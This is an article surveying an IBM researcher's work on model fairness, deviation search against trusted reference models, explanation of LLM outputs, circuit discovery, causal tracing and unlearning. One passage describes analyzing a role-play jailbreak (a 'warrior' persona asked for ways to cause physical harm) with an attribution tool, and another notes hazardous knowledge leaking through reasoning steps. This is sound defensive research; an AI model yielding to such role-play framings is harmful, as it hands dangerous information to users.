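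Larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, with correlations of −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain, but the models also differed in architecture and pretraining data, so the effect of size could not be isolated. More training data kept reducing the gap on Jigsaw after accuracy had leveled off, but on the much smaller HateXplain, the gap went up and down.

Baldini and colleagues then tried two ways of adjusting outputs without retraining, both developed for tables of data. A 2016 method by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro changes some yes/no predictions at random, with probabilities that equalize the error rates. It reduced the gaps effectively but lowered accuracy somewhat, and it gives only one solution. The Fair Score Transformer, from a 2020 paper led by Wei, adjusts the predicted probabilities as little as possible while meeting a fairness limit, so the user can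 choose among several trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. In one case it halved the gap for religion and reduced accuracy by only 2%.

For the language model BERT on Jigsaw, the transformer cut the gap from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. The gap for texts that mention LGBT people stayed at 0.15. Both methods ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop. But Wei's original software sometimes failed to finish on Jigsaw, so the team had to derive a faster solution for one step.

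All these measurements require knowing which group a record belongs to, and many datasets don't include that. Baldini and colleagues had labels for what each text mentioned but not for who wrote it, so they could not check whether the models treated some writers worse than others. They urged researchers to add group labels to datasets. Where that is impossible, indirect evidence might help. Varshney studied this with other colleagues in a 2021 article on unobserved protected attributes.

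### Searching for the largest disagreement

Group averages can look fine while a model gives a dangerous answer to a rare case. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed looking for such cases by comparing the model f with a reference model f₀ that people already trust. The task is to

maximize D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

where D measures the gap between the two outputs and C is the set of allowed inputs. C should include anything the model might conceivably meet, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference could be an established credit score, a decision tree that engineers have checked or the version of a product already in use. A maker of medical devices, for instance, could offer a small maximum deviation as evidence that an updated model is equivalent to the one regulators approved.

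In an invented example, two small decision trees score loan applicants from 0 to 1. The model uses only income, and the reference uses only debt.

| Applicant | Model | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| High income, low debt | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| High income, high debt | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The maximum deviation is 0.5, for applicants with high income and high debt. If the lender excludes high debt from the allowed inputs, the maximum falls to 0.4, for applicants with low income and low debt.

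The search is exact for any two decision trees and works as in the table. Every case that reaches a given leaf gets the same score, so the algorithm only has to compare pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that the same allowed input can reach. Trees with 20 and 30 leaves need at most 600 comparisons.

The algorithm is also exact for linear and additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. The reference score is constant within each leaf of a reference tree, so the gap between the two scores is largest where the model's score is highest or lowest. If the features can vary independently, the algorithm finds those points by handling one feature at a time.

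A random forest is harder to check because the number of possible leaf combinations multiplies with each tree. The algorithm builds combinations tree by tree and drops any whose upper bound on the deviation is below the largest deviation already found, much like the branch-and-bound search in Wei's thesis. If it stops early, it still gives a range that contains the maximum deviation.

For neural networks, Wei and colleagues had only general methods that query the model repeatedly. They proved a tighter guarantee when both models are interpretable, which here means that the inputs divide into a few known regions where the outputs change smoothly. Even then, with ten features and the simplest kind of smoothness, halving the bound on the error takes about 4,000 times as many queries.

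### When the reference is wrong

The case studies show why a person has to examine each large gap. On the Adult dataset, the search compared an additive model with a decision tree and identified a range of capital losses, $1,598 to $1,759, where the additive model's score dropped sharply. People who report such losses usually have high incomes, so the drop was probably an artifact.

On US mortgage data, an additive model gave much higher approval probabilities than the reference tree to some applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of income. It gave great weight to their preapproval requests. An expert might well prefer the tree's estimates here. The largest gaps in the opposite direction involved applicants with incomes of at most $28,500 and loans slightly larger than the property's value. The tree put them in a broad category with an approval probability of 0.652, while the additive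 model scored them lower. Here the tree was probably too crude, and the lower scores were an improvement.

Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation from the reference model as a reason to investigate, and advise against choosing models simply by minimizing it. A small deviation can also mislead. If a lender uses a discriminatory old model as the reference, an exact copy of that model has a maximum deviation of zero. The search also ignores how likely each input is, so the worst case may be one that never occurs. IBM kept the code proprietary, which makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

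These studies predate today's large language models, which write open-ended text instead of returning a single score. Wei and Varshney continued the fairness research with a 2023 paper led by Brianna Richardson on reducing bias by adding, removing or relabeling training examples. Varshney's later publications include Granite Guardian (2025), IBM's safeguard for language models, and a July 2026 workshop paper on making such guardrails more efficient to run. Wei did not co-write either. He has turned to questions such as how training data shapes a model, the subject of a 2025 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Dhurandhar, Amit*, in work with Dhurandhar and Ramamurthy.

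## Explaining and changing large language models

A large language model (LLM) has billions of weights, so nobody can read it the way they would read a rule set. Much of Wei's research since 2024 has been on explaining LLMs through their input text or their internal activity. He has also joined projects on changing how they behave.

### Tracing a summary back to its source

Someone who reads an LLM's summary of a legal document may want to know which passages it came from. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, which gives each part of the source text an attribution score for how much it influenced the output. The team presented the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Wei and Lucas Monteiro Paes, then at Harvard University, contributed equally and are the first two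 of its 11 authors.

The method adapts LIME and SHAP, two established ways of explaining a prediction by altering the input and measuring how the result changes. Both need a model that returns a number, but an LLM returns text. Its inputs can also be whole articles or papers, and every query costs money or takes computing time.

MExGen first splits the source into units such as sentences. It deletes one or a few of them, runs the LLM on what remains, and repeats this with other deletions. A "scalarizer" then turns each result into a number. If the LLM's probabilities are available, the number is

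S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the altered source, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the ℓ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original output. S measures how likely the LLM is to write the original output from x. If deleting a sentence lowers S sharply, the output depended on that sentence. Many commercial LLMs return only text, without the probabilities S needs. For these, MExGen can measure how similar the new output is to the original, for example with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts.

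The next step converts these numbers into one score per unit. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one unit at a time and records the drop in S. It can miss a fact that two sentences both state, because deleting either one changes little. C-LIME, the team's variant of LIME, deletes up to two or three units at a time, fits a linear regression that predicts S from which units are present, and uses the regression weights as the scores. C-LIME needs about five or ten altered texts per unit, while LIME by default uses thousands, however short the input. L-SHAP, a local version of SHAP, averages a unit's effect over different deletions among its neighbors.

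MExGen then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and computes the scores again. Suppose an article has 40 sentences of ten phrases each. Splitting every sentence would give 400 units to score, but splitting only the top three gives 67 (37 sentences and 30 phrases).

IBM's *MExGen Quick Start* applies C-LIME to an eight-sentence news article about a human skull found beside the M54 motorway in England. A small summarization model reduced the article to one sentence about police finding more remains while investigating a skull on a motorway in Shropshire.

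| Sentence in the article | Score |
|---|---|
| Police found "further skeletal remains" near the skull | 0.629 |
| Workers found the skull beside an M54 slip road near Telford | 0.515 |
| A detective called the investigation very early | 0.030 |
| The slip road is still partly closed | 0.022 |
| Archaeologists may help | −0.005 |

Two sentences account for nearly all the influence, since the other three scored below 0.01. The summary repeats the phrase about skeletal remains almost word for word, but changes "M54 slip road" to "motorway". These two phrases stood out when Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the article's top sentences into phrases.

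The word "Shropshire" is in the summary but not in the article. The model probably learned during training that Telford is in Shropshire, and scores for parts of the input cannot show that.

### Testing the scores

To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The area under the resulting curve is larger when the highest-ranked text mattered more to the output. MExGen did better on this measure than PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for text, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, C-LIME scored 56.4 on question answering, compared with 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. On one set of news summaries, the gap was only 22.4 to 20.2. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail articles, where PartitionSHAP led 33.2 to 32.1. Leave-one-out was always within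 2.5 points of the best MExGen variant, so the more elaborate algorithms added little.

The team also asked two LLMs to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary the models had just written. The table compares these rankings with those from the best MExGen variant.

| Articles and model | Measure of change | MExGen | LLM's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Granite 3.3 | Probability | 19.0 | 9.5 |
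| XSum, Granite 3.3 | Text only | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSum, DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite 3.3 | Probability | 17.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite 3.3 | Text only | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3 | Text only | 14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen did better than the LLMs in every comparison, although DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, came close on CNN/Daily Mail. The test suits MExGen because MExGen calculates its scores the same way the test does, by deleting text and measuring the change, while the LLMs had to answer without trying any deletions.

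In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared explanations of news summaries, shown as highlighted text. 57% thought that explanations based on BERTScore better reflected how the model wrote the summary, while 35% chose those based on probabilities. This is encouraging for people who can see only an LLM's text, because BERTScore doesn't need the model's probabilities. But participants did not rate C-LIME significantly above PartitionSHAP, even though C-LIME scored 13.6 and PartitionSHAP 9.4 in an automated evaluation on the same model and dataset. They also did not significantly prefer a mix of sentences and phrases to sentences alone. The study measured people's impressions, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, and an explanation can look right without reflecting what the model used.

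They also warn that a developer could manipulate explanations to hide a model's undesirable behavior. Because MExGen only needs to query the model, they suggest that someone other than the developer run it, using a large number of queries.

### The ICX360 toolkit

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) presents In-Context Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that combines MExGen with two other methods. Wei, the first author, led the project with Ronny Luss of IBM. Wei and his colleagues argue that people now use LLMs for tasks with serious consequences and need to know why a model gave a particular answer. A doctor might want to see what an LLM's advice is based on before diagnosing a patient, and a consultant might question parts of a sales forecast before acting on it. They think people also want explanations for everyday tasks, such as planning a vacation.

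One of the added methods, CELL, searches for small changes to a prompt that would change the response in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original response. The other, Token Highlighter, needs access to the model's internals because it uses gradients to measure how strongly each token of the prompt affects the probability of a given response.

Token Highlighter can help analyze jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the toolkit's example, the prompt asks the LLM to play a warrior who trains recruits in self-defense. The user measures how much each part of the prompt pushes the model toward an answer that begins by agreeing to help. The request for ways to cause physical harm scores highest, at 0.19, followed by the sentence that sets up the warrior role, at 0.15.

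All three methods give post-hoc explanations of single responses, so Rudin's criticism of such explanations applies to them too.

### Finding circuits by regression

To understand what happens inside a model, researchers look for circuits, small networks of internal components that produce a given behavior. Individual neurons make poor components because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network, helps by representing a layer's activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature tends to respond to a single concept, such as words ending in "-self".

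The drawback is the number of features. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and its autoencoders turn the 768 numbers that each layer produces for a token into 32,768 features. So the features of two neighboring layers have over a billion possible links between them, too many to test one by one.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed CircuitLasso, which finds the links by regression. Naiyu Yin of Lehigh University is the first of six authors and Wei the second. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, the method solves

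minimize ‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the features of the two layers. Each column holds the feature values for one sentence, averaged over its tokens. Each entry of A is the weight of one link. The first term is the error in predicting the later features from the earlier ones. The second term, the lasso penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, where λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes the solution toward fewer links.

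In an invented example, three uncorrelated earlier features have best weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 without a penalty. A penalty that shrinks each weight by up to 0.1 leaves 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so two links remain. The remaining links form the circuit, and they can only run forward because the model computes its layers in order. The lasso penalty only approximates the count of non-zero coefficients that Wei used for sparse filters, but it makes much larger problems solvable.

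Nobody knows the true circuits of an ordinary LLM, so Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a collection of small models that other researchers built around known circuits. Here they linked the models' own components instead of autoencoder features. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how replacing a component's activity would change the output, and with an improved version, EAP-ig. The errors below are averages over the 16 synthetic cases, and the times also include one realistic language task.

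| | CircuitLasso | EAP-ig | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed links per case | 1.90 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| False links per case | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Share of true links found | 40% | 49% | 30% |
| Seconds per case | 16.3 | 49.1 | 33.7 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that CircuitLasso is as accurate as EAP-ig in a third of the running time. The two methods had identical results in 11 of the 16 cases, but EAP-ig made fewer errors in all four cases where their average error counts differed. The known circuits have only two to eight links, with an average of 3.3, so an empty diagram would average 3.3 errors, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso and 2.19 for EAP-ig. CircuitLasso found no correct links in four cases, and EAP-ig found none in one. Users can put some trust in the links CircuitLasso reports, but it will probably miss more than half of the real ones.

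CircuitLasso saves computation by running the model less. Both methods run it once on each text to record its activity, but EAP-ig then needs another forward pass and a backward pass, while CircuitLasso needs only the regression. The computation required for the regression grows with roughly the square of the number of places in the model that the user wants to connect, so an advantage is guaranteed only when the texts are long enough relative to that number.

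The time saved was larger in a practical test on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The task was to predict professions from biographies, using training data in which profession was strongly correlated with gender. The researchers used regression to find the features that mattered for the prediction, picked out the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. This took 107 seconds of computing, compared with 908 for SHIFT, an intervention-based method. After retraining, the classifiers were 96.9% and 96.0% accurate on balanced data. The test used features from a single layer, so it supports using regression to select features but doesn't test the links between layers.

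### What the GPT-2 links mean

Yin and colleagues studied GPT-2 small using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They linked the features of successive layers, then used the last layer's features to predict acceptability. They labeled each important feature by looking at the words that activated it, and checked some labels by changing a word. In "He said that himself was hungry", the value of the "-self" feature fell from 1.35 to 0 when they replaced "himself" with "him".

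Some concepts persisted across layers. The researchers could follow "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12, with a feature in layer 11 that responded only to "himself". A hunger feature in layer 9 led to an eating feature in layer 10, which makes sense. Other links were harder to interpret. An eating feature in layer 8 led to the hunger feature in layer 9, and a hunger feature in layer 11 led to "-self" in layer 12. The researchers call this last link a spurious correlation.

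The sentence about "himself" shows how such a link can arise without any causal influence. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect what it computed at the earlier word "himself". But the regression uses averages over whole sentences, so it can link the two features merely because the words often occur together. The order of the layers rules out backward links but not a common cause.

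Yin and colleagues say that users should not read the weights as exact causal effects. They removed features from GPT-2 itself and found that their circuits performed about as well as SHIFT's. But they removed individual links only in the regression model, so this test does not show that GPT-2 uses those links.

The final prediction was also weak, with 72.8% accuracy on new sentences, compared with 69.1% when the penalty was strong enough to remove nearly all the weights. The circuit therefore provides little evidence about how GPT-2 might judge grammar, though it may still show how concepts persist from layer to layer.

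### Testing causes directly

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026), Zirui Yan of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Wei and three colleagues look for the causes of a model's behavior by intervening in the model. For example, they run the model on the prompt "The technician told the customer that she" and on a copy that ends in "he". They then rerun the original prompt, replacing the activity of some components with values from the "he" run. If the model becomes more likely to continue with "had completed the repair" than with "could pay with cash", those components contribute to a gender stereotype.

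Most earlier studies overwrote one component or one layer at a time. Yan and colleagues found that overwriting two components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, so ranking them individually can miss the best combination. They therefore search for a whole set:

maximize ℓ(m) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ S

The vector m has a 1 for each component to overwrite and a 0 for the rest, ℓ is the average change in the chosen behavior, and S is the largest number of components allowed. The entries of m are on/off switches, as in Wei's filter problem, but GPT-2's largest version has 76,800 neurons of the kind the researchers studied. They let each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which mixes the old and new activity, and add the penalty λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂mᵀ(1 − m). The first term favors small sets. The second is zero when every switch is fully on or off and largest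 when all are at one half. The algorithm strengthens both terms as it searches. Unlike branch-and-bound, it cannot guarantee finding the best set.

In GPT-2 medium, overwriting the 10% of attention heads selected by the new method raised the relative likelihood of the anti-stereotypical continuation by 20.3% on average. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Choosing the heads with the largest individual effects gave 19.1%. A greedy search that added one head at a time reached 20.8% but took almost six hours, compared with under two minutes for the new method. On the same dataset with a small Llama model, ranking heads by their individual effects did better than the new method when 10% were overwritten, 45.0% to 36.6%.

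Unlike regression, these experiments support the causal claim that changing these components changes this behavior. But the user has to choose the behavior and the alternative prompt in advance, and the result is a list of components without the links between them. The two methods could be combined, using CircuitLasso to propose links with little compute and interventions to test the important ones. Complete explanations may remain unattainable, and Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

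### Changing what a model does

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge or behavior from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is harder in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) showed that knowledge can disappear from the answers but remain in these steps. Changsheng Wang and Chongyu Fan of Michigan State University led the work, and Wei is the fifth of eight authors.

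They began with an existing method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity toward a random vector when it processes text it should forget, and keeps the activity close to the original on other text. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, RMU removed the knowledge from the final answers, but 19.7% of the reasoning texts still revealed something relevant, such as which options were wrong. The model also became worse at mathematics. Forcing it to skip its reasoning, or discouraging words such as "wait" that often introduce second thoughts, did not reliably stop the leaks.

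The team's own method, R²MU, also applies the random push to the reasoning text, and trains the model on worked reasoning examples to preserve its skills. Wang and colleagues report that it significantly reduced leakage in DeepSeek models with 8 and 14 billion parameters while preserving their general reasoning ability.

*REDaCT* (2026), a later paper that proposes a rival method, reports that models treated with R²MU failed to finish their reasoning on 95% to 100% of its test questions about the forgotten material. Some of the reduction in leakage may therefore come from this failure rather than from coherent answers that leave out the forbidden knowledge.

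Unlearning is one form of steering, which means changing an LLM's behavior. AI Steerability 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM researchers presented at ACL in 2026, covers four places to intervene:

- the input, by changing the prompt
- the structure, by changing the model's weights or architecture
- the state, by changing its internal activations and attention while it runs
- the output, by changing how it selects the next words

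Users can combine several methods and compare the results on the same task. Erik Miehling is the first author, and Wei's author page in the ACL Anthology lists Wei as the tenth of 13.
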